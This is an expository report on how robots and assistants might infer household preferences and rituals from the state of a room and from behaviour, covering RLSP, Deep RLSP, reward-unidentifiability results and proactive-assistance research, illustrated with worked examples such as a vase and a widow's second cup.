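If the world is deterministic, the program computes the gradient for a single past by totalling the features along it and subtracting the totals expected from someone with weights θ who started in the same place. Suppose the program starts with weights under which Alice does not mind broken vases. Someone with those weights would often break the vase, but no past that ends with an intact vase includes a breakage. The difference is negative, so the program lowers the weight on broken vases and repeats the calculation. A prior that favours moderate weights stops them from growing without limit.

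### An intact vase as evidence

A calculation with numbers invented for this report shows how strong this evidence can be. Someone passes a vase ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would break it. If they are indifferent, they pick each route half the time, so the chance that the vase survives is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. If breaking it carries a penalty of 2, the Boltzmann rule gives them an 88% chance of avoiding it on each pass, and the vase survives all ten with a probability of about 0.28. An intact vase is therefore about 288 times as likely if they care about it as if they are indifferent. This example applies the penalty only once, whereas RLSP would apply it at every step after the breakage.

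Even if the program initially assumed that only one in a hundred objects in people's way mattered to them, evidence of 288 to 1 that this one did would raise the probability to about 74%.

The same vase is weak evidence of how much the person cares. With a penalty of 5 instead of 2, it survives with a probability of about 0.94, which is only 3.3 times as likely. Someone who quite likes the vase and someone who inherited it from their mother will probably leave the room in the same state. This is a serious limitation for a household robot, because its decision to act, ask or hold back depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

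A vase that is never on the person's route survives whether or not they care about it, so its survival is no evidence either way. Unfortunately, people tend to keep treasured things where nobody will bump into them. Putting a vase on a high shelf takes effort, so a program could learn something from its placement, but only if the program simulated far enough back to include the day someone put the vase there.

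### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. In each, the robot received either an instruction that left out something Alice wanted or no instruction at all. They compared RLSP with three other methods. The first only follows the instruction. The second also penalises the robot for changing any feature of the room from how it found it. The third, relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

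| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking, no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction mentions the train | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
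| Batteries, instruction omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since its position at that moment did not help explain Alice's actions.

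In the battery test, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice starts with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run, and it fetched the other battery when the train needed it. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because that would explain the missing battery almost as well. This mistake did no harm in the test, but a robot that acted on it elsewhere might throw batteries away.

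RLSP failed in one case, where a vase stood far from Alice's usual route but directly on the robot's. It gave broken vases a weight of nearly zero, and the robot walked through the vase. The inference was reasonable, because Alice had never needed to avoid the vase, but the robot wrongly treated the lack of evidence that she cared about it as permission to break it.

RLSP avoided the vase when Shah and colleagues did not specify where Alice had started and let the program assume she could have started anywhere. Some of her possible routes then passed the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she preferred not to break it. The same change corrected a small error in the original vase test, where RLSP had inferred that Alice liked carpets because her most likely routes crossed them.

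These successes came under favorable conditions. The researchers chose the features by hand, and the program had an exact model of what every action would do. They also tuned the weight each method gave the instruction relative to its other reward or penalty. That tuning requires a known right answer, which nobody has written down in a real home.

### How long someone has lived there

RLSP requires an assumption about how many steps Alice has been acting for, and Shah and colleagues tested it with wrong numbers. When the number was too small, the program learned little, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. When it was too large, the program still learned what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that someone is being careful.

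But overestimating how long Alice had been acting made RLSP worse at learning tasks to perform. If Alice has put only two apples in the basket in 100 steps, the program infers that she does not care much about apples. In the battery test, the observed state was possible only if she had waited until the 98th step to deliver the battery, which hardly any reward function would lead her to do. RLSP's performance then fell towards that of a robot that simply follows its instructions.

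Many rituals are rare, so a program that ignores how seldom the occasion arises would badly underestimate how much people care about them. Suppose a family marks a child's height on a door frame every birthday and has made eight marks in eight years. A program that assumes they could have made a mark on any day would infer that they hardly care about marking. But if someone has often cleaned the hallway without wiping off the pencil, the program has good evidence that the family wants the marks to stay.

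### Learning a skill from a single moment

RLSP adds up every possible past, which is feasible only in a very small world. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which uses a sample of pasts instead. It simulates backwards from the observed state by alternating between two neural networks, one that predicts what the person has just done and one that predicts what the world looked like before that. It then simulates forwards from the start of this reconstructed past, using its current estimate of the reward, and compares the two simulations. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulation and lowers it for the others. Deep RLSP also learns the features, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

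Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots, including a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. They trained each robot on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP a single moment from the robot's movement. That moment included the speed of every joint as well as its position, so it contained more information than a photograph would. They compared the result with GAIL, an existing imitation method that also received the robot's action at that moment, and with a simple rule that rewards the robot for staying close to the observed state.

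| Task, learned from one moment | Deep RLSP | Staying close to the observed state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 30% | 1% | 100% |
| Cheetah running forwards | 35% | 49% | −2% |
| Cheetah running backwards | 43% | 93% | −3% |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 55% | 75% | 29% |

Each percentage is a robot's average score over three runs, as a share of the score of a robot trained on the true reward. In some cases the results varied widely between runs. The spread for Deep RLSP on the pole task suggests that it succeeded in one run and failed in the other two.

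The simple rule did better than Deep RLSP at running and hopping. A cheetah's posture and speed in mid-run define running so well that the program barely needs to reconstruct the past. Reconstructing the past helped more with less obvious skills. Given a single moment, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell on its back. The simple rule produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 moments to match the original closely. The researchers judged these skills by watching videos, because their attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive.

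A home contains some things that should stay as they are and others that are meant to be used up. The simple rule of keeping everything as it is works well for a vase, but it failed the battery test because it implied that nobody should use up the batteries. It would fail in the same way with a half-burned candle on a dining table. The family lights that candle, and a robot that tried to keep it at its present height would get in their way.

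In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) could simulate only about ten steps into the past with Deep RLSP before errors built up, and results were worse at thirty steps. This is a limitation for reading rooms, because people arrange their homes over years. Lindner and Shah also point out that the "human" and the "robot" in these experiments had the same body, so the program could directly imitate what it inferred. They thought their way of learning features and models was unlikely to work for real robots.

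### Unfinished tasks and crowded shelves

RLSP assumes that the robot arrives just as Alice finishes what she was doing. If the robot entered a dining room at half past five and found three of the five places laid, it would infer that the family wanted only three places laid. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption. Its algorithm considers pasts of any length and allows the snapshot to come from any point in the activity. It borrows methods from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera to the lamp, and needs about ten simulated paths for each possible goal, compared with more than 300,000 for an earlier method.

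In one test by Chandra and colleagues, a fire alarm interrupts someone who is spelling a word with six lettered blocks. From the blocks left on the table, the program infers which word the person was spelling and which blocks they had touched. Across the tests, the program's answers correlated strongly with similar judgements made by 200 people.

This result measures how closely the algorithm agrees with human guesses, which are good when everyone knows the possible goals. A visitor who saw a place laid for someone who had died would probably guess that one more person was coming to dinner, and a program that reasons as people do would make the same mistake. The algorithm also has to check every possible goal in turn, so it cannot infer a ritual that nobody has put on its list.

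Research on tidying robots uses the present state of a home in a simpler way. *ConSOR* (2023) describes a program that infers from a partly filled pantry how the owner has organised it, then puts the remaining items where they fit, without simulating what the owner did or how much effort it took. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) compared several such programs on arrangements by 72 people, who had each sorted household objects into a pictured space such as a fridge or a display shelf. The paper's own program, which used a 2023 version of GPT-4, considered both the objects already on the shelves and examples of the same person's earlier arrangements. It put 59% of objects where the person had. *ConSOR*, which used only the current shelves, matched the person's placement for 37% of objects, or 31% when the kind of space was not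 in its training data.

An accuracy of 59% is better than it sounds, because people often have more than one acceptable place for a jar of peanut butter. The 108 online raters who judged the results tolerated most variations and objected mainly to irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. However, the raters didn't know the people whose shelves they were judging, so they would not be upset, as a resident might be, to find the wrong mug in an otherwise reasonable place.

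Ramachandruni and Chernova found that stray objects, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, misled their program, and they plan to make the program ignore such objects. This is sensible for groceries but risks missing rituals, because an object with a special meaning often stands apart from others of its kind. Such a filter would remove a chipped cup left on the counter when all the other cups are in the cupboard. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) lists four reasons for where people put things: practical use of space, convenience born of habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. A program limited to these four would have to file the cup under habit, because the list does not include sentimental value.

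### Rituals that leave no trace

Suppose a family lays a special breakfast table on birthdays, with candles and a paper crown, and clears it by evening. A robot that looks at the kitchen that night sees a clean table. It would see the same table in a home that had never held such a breakfast, so it cannot infer the ritual from the state of the room. Clearing a table takes effort, so the robot could also reasonably infer that the family likes the table clear, and then remove the crown on the next birthday before anyone comes downstairs.

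Better cameras would extend the evidence only slightly. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (Bacca, Conteras and colleagues, 2026) notes that countless events could have led to the scene in one ordinary photograph. The study therefore added thermal and ultraviolet cameras, which can detect the warmth a person leaves on a chair or the skin oils on a surface. Its dataset has 100 scenes of people sitting, touching things, moving objects and spilling liquids. Each recording continues for three minutes after the event, because the traces fade within seconds or minutes. With such a camera, an assistant might be able to tell that someone has just left the grandmother's chair, but by evening it could not tell who said the blessing at breakfast.

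Other rituals leave a trace that doesn't show everything people value about them. A clean porch is good evidence that somebody wants it clean, but the Indian women who sweep theirs each morning with the *Lakshmi jhadu* also care that a person does the sweeping. RLSP cannot represent this because its reward depends only on the state, so a porch gets the same score whether a robot or a person swept it.

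A robot could observe the room many times instead of once. Deep RLSP accepts several states and averages what it learns from them, and hourly photographs over a year would capture the table set for a birthday. But a camera would then be monitoring the household continuously, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could make better use of the recordings.

### Clutter that nobody chose

RLSP can also infer preferences from a mess that nobody wanted. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so it is poor evidence of how clean he would like it to be. In principle, the program could infer that Bob values his work more than tidying, but it would need features for his work and a realistic idea of how long cleaning takes. Without them, it would find only that Bob did not pick up his clothes for weeks, although he could have.

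Even a careful person cannot always tell clutter from a keepsake. Lindner and Shah mention a business card with a piece of gum on it, which might be rubbish or might have sentimental value. They contrast this with an elaborate house of cards, which any visitor would avoid knocking over because somebody must have put a lot of work into it. Effort suggests that the house of cards matters, but many meaningful things took no effort. If a widower has never moved his wife's reading glasses from the windowsill, the only effort RLSP could detect is that he has dusted around them.

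If several people live in a home, its state may not match what any of them wants. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single person arranged everything, and that real environments will probably need new algorithms. For the Taiwanese family that disagreed about the water heater, RLSP would treat the current temperature setting as the whole household's preference.

### Preserving a room and performing a task

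In the gridworlds, RLSP learned to avoid breaking a vase after seeing it intact, and to pick more apples after seeing some in a basket. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether a robot should infer tasks like apple picking, because it might do them instead of the task Alice had given it. For example, it might pick apples when she had asked it to fetch a ladder.

We have more reason to trust a robot to leave a room as it is than to perform tasks it has inferred from the room. The evidence is stronger, since overestimating how long Alice had been there spoiled what RLSP learned about tasks but not what it learned about avoiding breakages. Mistakes also usually do less harm. Someone can tell a robot to throw away an old newspaper it wrongly left on the table, but a robot that wrongly decides the family collects newspapers may keep bringing in more.

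An assistant can infer a household ritual correctly and still be wrong to perform it. For example, a robot that works out that the pencil marks on a door frame record a child's height should leave them there. It shouldn't measure the child and add the next mark while the parents are at work, because the family would miss the occasion.

A robot that preserved everything would be useless, however, because every chore changes something. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot that is penalized for affecting its surroundings. When asked for coffee, it might buy a cup instead of making one, to avoid using the water and the coffee machine. One of their proposals is to divide Alice's reward into the task she was doing and a "frame" of things she wants to stay the same. The robot would respect the frame and ignore her task.

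*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* suggests finding the frame by studying several people who have different tasks but avoid the same damage. That would work for vases, since almost nobody wants theirs broken, but it would miss the chipped cup, which matters to only one family. The paper's other suggestion, to study one person whose tasks change over time, suits rituals better. If the cup stays on the counter through ordinary weekdays, a dinner party and a spring clean, it probably belongs to the frame.

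A robot can also judge whether it is a good time to change anything in a room. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a robot vacuum cleaner took pictures of a living room, and the language model GPT-4o decided whether the robot should start cleaning. Despite the low viewpoint and partly blocked images, the model could generally work out what people were doing and weigh a clean floor against disturbing them. This would stop the robot from vacuuming during a family prayer, although it could still throw away the candle stub afterwards.

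When the instruction and the state of the room conflict, RLSP adds the two rewards, with a weight that sets how much each counts. Shah and Krasheninnikov call this a simple heuristic and say that, ideally, the robot would ask Alice. The algorithm could help it choose what to ask. Shah and colleagues also tried a slower version that estimates a range of plausible reward weights instead of a single best guess, and they suggest using it to find features that the program is sure about but that conflict with the instruction. For example, an instruction to clean the hallway would cover the pencil marks on the door frame, but they have survived eight years of cleaning, so a robot that noticed this could ask about them before scrubbing.

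## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about preferences

RLSP can infer from an intact vase that Alice cares about it, but only because the method assumes she mostly acts on her values. If she had spent weeks trying to break the vase and kept failing, the room would look the same. That explanation is implausible, but ruling it out requires some knowledge of people that the room does not contain.

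### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if people always did what was best for them, their behaviour would fit many reward functions. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. The simplest example is a reward function that gives zero to every situation. It always fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, because everything a person does is optimal if nothing is worth more than anything else. An assistant that accepted this function would conclude, whatever a family did, that the family does not care who sits in the grandmother's chair.

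Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit. Call the action that the person takes in each state a₁. Their behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P_a₁ and P_a give the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. The discount rate γ, a number below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The last two terms give the long-run value of each state if the person carries on as usual. The whole expression compares where a₁ leads with where a would lead, and it must never be negative, because then a would be the better action. A reward of zero in every state always passes this test, and so does twice any reward function that passes.

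Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour by preferring those that make the person's action much better than the next best one, and those with small rewards in only a few states. These are sensible rules of thumb, but they come from the programmer rather than the person's behaviour.

The Boltzmann rule removes much of the problem. Someone who did not care about a cup would leave it out half the time, so a reward of zero does not fit a person who leaves it out on 88% of evenings. If people are Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits their behaviour perfectly ranks the possible ways of behaving in the same order. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve more of the ambiguity by observing the same person in sufficiently different environments. For example, a program could compare how a family treats its cups at home and in a holiday cottage.

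### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that observing more environments may not resolve. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including habits, biases and forgetfulness. Together these produce a policy π, a full account of what the person does in every situation:

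p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's policy, meaning how they act in each situation. The policy does not determine the reward function, which describes what the person wants, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 10 does not determine either number. Every possible reward function fits the policy, because it can be paired with a planner (a procedure for choosing actions) that ignores the reward and does what the person did.

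Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They give three such "degenerate" pairs, and the table shows each one for a woman who sets out two cups for breakfast.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
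| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | Nothing matters to her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does, including her slips |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and does it anyway |

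All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly. To show that they are also simple, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward, turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

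A similar argument applies to the true pair of planner and reward function. If we reverse the reward function, so that everything good becomes bad, and also reverse the planner, so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same and the program becomes only slightly longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

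Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may change their mind, so the account must include judgements that the behaviour does not settle.

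The proof has a loophole because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single symbol 0, but they would need to know the true pair first.

### Two cups on the breakfast table

Suppose a widow lives with an assistant that can clear the table. On 26 of 30 mornings she sets out two cups but drinks from only one. She may value having the second cup there because it was her husband's. If the cup is worth 2 more to her than an empty place, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she will set it out on 88% of mornings. Or she may set it out only from habit, after forty years of doing so, and would not miss it. A program can represent the habit as a reward of zero and a planner that sets out the second cup 88% of the time regardless of the reward. Both explanations predict the second cup on about 26 mornings in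 30.

Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Here, what she did each morning is equally likely under both, including on the four mornings when she set out one cup. If the assistant starts with a 20% chance that the cup matters to her, it will still be at 20% after 30 mornings or 3,000. Another sensor could have helped the thermostat that went on cooling a house for a visiting daughter, but it wouldn't help here, because this assistant already sees everything that happens at the table.

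It still has to decide what to do. Suppose that clearing the cup away loses 50 if it matters to her and gains 1 if it does not. Asking costs 2, and she answers truthfully. On average:

- Clearing it away scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2.
- Asking first scores 0.8 × 1 − 2 = −1.2, because the assistant then clears the cup only if it does not matter.
- Leaving it alone scores 0.

The assistant should leave the cup alone, even though the cup is probably just a habit. The table shows how the scores change with the chance that the cup matters.

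| Chance that the cup matters | Clear it away | Ask first | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −9.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5% | −1.55 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 2% | −0.02 | −1.02 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.49 | −1.01 | 0 |

Clearing the cup away is the best option only when the chance is below gain ÷ (gain + loss), which is 1/51, or just under 2%. Watching more mornings like these cannot lower the chance, so observation alone will never make clearing the cup the best option.

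Asking is never the best option with these numbers, because it subtracts 2 from the score and can add at most 1. But the numbers cover only one morning, and an answer can stay useful for longer. If clearing the cup gains 1 every morning, asking once scores 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4 over three mornings, which is better than leaving the cup alone. An assistant that remembers answers therefore has more reason to ask. However, a question about a dead husband's cup may well hurt enough to subtract far more than 2.

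The calculation also depends on beliefs the assistant could not have inferred from the cups. It gives no weight to the possibility that the widow hates the second cup and sets it out anyway, in which case clearing it away would be a kindness. It also assumes leaving things alone is safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about robots that know nothing about the reward. Whatever such a robot does, even if it does nothing, there is some reward function for which its regret (how far it falls short of the best result) is at least half the largest regret possible.

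### Assumptions about people

People make these judgements about each other all the time. A neighbour who saw the two cups would probably think of the husband first and would hardly consider that the widow might hate the cup. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must share what they call "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

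Their example is a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. If she wants the money, she has worked out the odds and expects to win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him, she has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand, and she is calling so that he can win. She makes the same move in both cases, even though the reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which one she had. In practice we would watch her in other games, but we would rely on normative assumptions to interpret those too.

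A current language model has probably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, in which people often explain one another's behaviour. It could estimate the chance that a widow's second cup matters to her before observing any of her breakfasts. Trusting what people write about motives is itself a normative assumption, though a reasonable one.

Programs might also learn a person's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A program that instead assumed the student was overvaluing short-term pleasures might infer that they enjoy writing late at night. An assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy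 writing it again.

To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They tested both versions on simulated people in small grid worlds. These people had biases such as impatience or overconfidence, and half of them also chose with Boltzmann noise. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for it.

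| What the program assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best option | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learns how the person plans, knowing the reward in some tasks | 90% |
| Learns how the person plans, starting from near-optimal planning | 86% |
| Learns planning and reward together, with no starting point | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With no assumption about how sensible the person is, the program learned almost nothing useful. The learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but they relied on a neural network that could only approximate planning. An exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour scored 98% when the simulated person was optimal and 9% when that person's choices included Boltzmann noise. The study used only simulated people, and it concluded that systems will need both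 data and knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

Knowing what the widow wants in some other tasks could help the assistant interpret the cup. If she says she wants to go to the new supermarket but keeps driving to the old one, the assistant learns that habit can override what she wants, which makes habit a more plausible explanation for the cup. But this inference assumes that people have the same biases in different tasks, which Shah and Gundotra's group call a strong assumption. Someone who drives out of habit may still lay a table deliberately.

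A known bias can even reveal a preference that rational behaviour would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person could head for either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. An overoptimistic person risks the fall to reach the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the person is overoptimistic, or going near the hole will look like a liking for danger.

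### What people say

Speech can separate explanations that the cups cannot. Suppose the widow's sister asks about the second cup at breakfast. If it matters to her, there is a 60% chance that she will mention her husband, and if it is a habit, there is a 5% chance. When she does mention him, the chance that the cup matters rises from 20% to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

If she says nothing about him, the chance falls to about 10%, which is still too high to justify clearing the cup away. Three such silences would bring it just below 2% if they were independent, but they probably are not, because someone too private to explain the cup to her sister is likely to say nothing the next time.

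This calculation assumes that people usually tell the truth about what they value, which is another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own accounts can establish what they value, because those accounts change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But an assistant can decide whether to throw away one cup without a complete theory of the widow's values. If people's remarks about what they value are usually accurate, one remark from her would be enough reason to keep it.

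An assistant that keeps notes must record where each belief came from. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes labelling every record in a personal archive as, for example, an observation, a quotation, an interpretation or something a model generated. If the assistant notes that "the second cup is a habit" and copies this into five weekly summaries, it still has only its original guess, but without labels it might later treat the summaries as five pieces of evidence. Alpay and Alpay also keep permission separate from everything else in the archive, so praising the assistant's helpfulness would not authorise it to clear the table.

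The widow may also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed. A cup may be a way of remembering someone in the first year after a death and a habit ten years later, or the other way round. An old remark is weaker evidence than a recent one, even if it was true when she made it.

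### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

If an assistant must assume something about how people act, a nearly correct assumption can still lead it to infer very wrong preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors, so the size of their effects matters. A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), proves that even tiny errors can have very large effects. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between the inferred and the true reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and they consider 0.5 a very large error.

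| What the program has slightly wrong | Largest possible error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How random the person's choices are | 0 |
| How often the person takes each action | Close to 1 |
| How much the person discounts the future | At least 0.5 |
| What each action leads to | At least 0.5 |

Opposite preferences sometimes produce nearly the same behaviour, so a small mistake about how often someone does something can matter. If the second cup is worth 0.01 to the widow, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she sets it out on 50.25% of mornings. If it is worth −0.01, the rule predicts 49.75%. No household could provide enough mornings to tell these apart. A mistake about such a weak preference would usually do little harm, but Skalse and Abate's scale doesn't account for the strength of preferences, so it counts the mistake as a complete reversal.

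More surprisingly, a small error in the assumed discount rate can outweigh a real preference. Suppose a reward function adds a credit when a person enters a state and subtracts it when they leave. If the credits and debits match the person's discount rate, they cancel out over time, so they do not affect behaviour, however large they are, and a program cannot detect them. If the program assumes a discount rate of 0.98 when the true rate is 0.99, they no longer cancel, and a credit of 1,000 leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, five times the value of the widow's cup. Estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so an error of 0.01 would be small.

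An assistant can misread the purpose of an action if it is wrong about what the person believes. A widow might set out a second cup because she thinks her neighbour may visit, even if the neighbour never does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar problem in AI systems, where an observer can only partly infer a system's model of the world from its behaviour.

The top row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. A program that misjudges how random someone's choices are will scale its estimates of all their values by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Setting out the cup on 88% of mornings fits a value of 2 for someone with a rationality parameter of 1, and a value of 20 for someone with a parameter of 0.1. If the widow is more erratic when half asleep than in the afternoon, and the program doesn't account for this, it will underestimate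 everything she values at breakfast, including how much she would mind losing the cup.

Skalse and Abate prove only what can go wrong in the worst case. A reward function that gives a credit of 1,000 for standing in the kitchen would be strange, and they acknowledge that ruling out such functions might avoid some of the problem, provided the true one is not ruled out too. They recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, checking the rewards it infers and combining it with other kinds of data.

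*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a more hopeful result. It considers a person who is slightly mistaken about their goal and so acts in every environment as if they had a reward function close to their true one. The reward the program learns then works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, who found that the Boltzmann model tolerates this kind of error. But the new result would not cover a widow whose cup is pure habit, because she acts as if the cup were worth 2 when it is worth nothing to her.

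Other researchers are making the models of people more realistic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers who do not notice everything on the road. It compares this approach with a standard method that assumes unlimited attention, which could account for someone driving over ice by assigning a reward to ice. A household assistant could make the same mistake by inferring that someone who walks past a wet towel every day wants it there, when they have not noticed it.

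### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of these methods assume that the widow either values the second cup or does not, and that the assistant only has to find out which. But Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, so the widow may have no preference about the second cup until the assistant asks.

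Some of the evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas they pay more attention to the odds when choosing.

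The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding of these reversals. They controlled for 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments eliminated them in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners.

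By that reasoning, people probably have fairly stable preferences about bedroom temperature, which they feel every night and can easily change. A widow who has never thought about why she sets out two cups may not have such a stable preference. If the assistant asks "Shall I put the spare cup away?", she may see it as clutter. If it asks "Is that your husband's cup?", she may see it as a keepsake, and she may sincerely answer yes to both questions. Either question could also lead her to start setting out the cup deliberately in his memory, or to feel embarrassed and stop.

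An answer someone works out on the spot may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the widow tells the assistant on Monday that it can clear the cup away, the assistant should put the cup in a cupboard she can reach, and check with her again before giving it to a charity shop.

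## Robots that fetch objects before they are asked

A robot can predict that a widow will set out a second cup tomorrow without knowing whether she does it from habit or in memory of her husband. Since at least 2022, Maithili Patel, Sonia Chernova and their colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology have worked on robots that make such predictions. The robots learn how objects move around a home each day, then bring out the cereal before breakfast and put it back afterwards.

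### Five simulated households

Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, tracked objects instead of people. A robot can't keep someone in view all day, and no program recognises everything people do at home, but objects that have moved can show what people are doing. For example, a bowl moved from the cupboard to the table is good evidence that someone is having breakfast.

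Researchers created the HOMER dataset (Household Object Movements from Everyday Routines) because they needed weeks of records of where everything in a home was. Existing datasets either tracked objects for only a few hours or covered weeks without tracking objects. HOMER covers five simulated households, each a four-room apartment with 108 objects, with 50 days for training and 10 for testing.

To make the routines realistic, the researchers asked 25 online workers at what hours of a typical day they would do each of 22 activities, such as showering or washing dishes. They discarded four workers' answers as nonsensical, grouped the rest into common habits and gave each household a mixture of these habits. Another 23 people supplied step-by-step scripts for the activities. A program then generated random days from the habits and scripts, so the routines are based on people's answers rather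 than on observations of their actual days.

Patel and Chernova's program represents a home as a graph. Every object and place is a point, and a line connects each object to its location, such as a spoon to a bowl and the bowl to a table. A graph neural network combines information from neighbouring lines with the time of day to estimate where each object will be ten minutes later. The program uses each forecast as input for the next to predict further ahead, and the robot moves the objects it expects the person to move.

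The table shows results for half-hour forecasts. FreMEn, the best earlier method, learns how often each object is in each place at different times of day.

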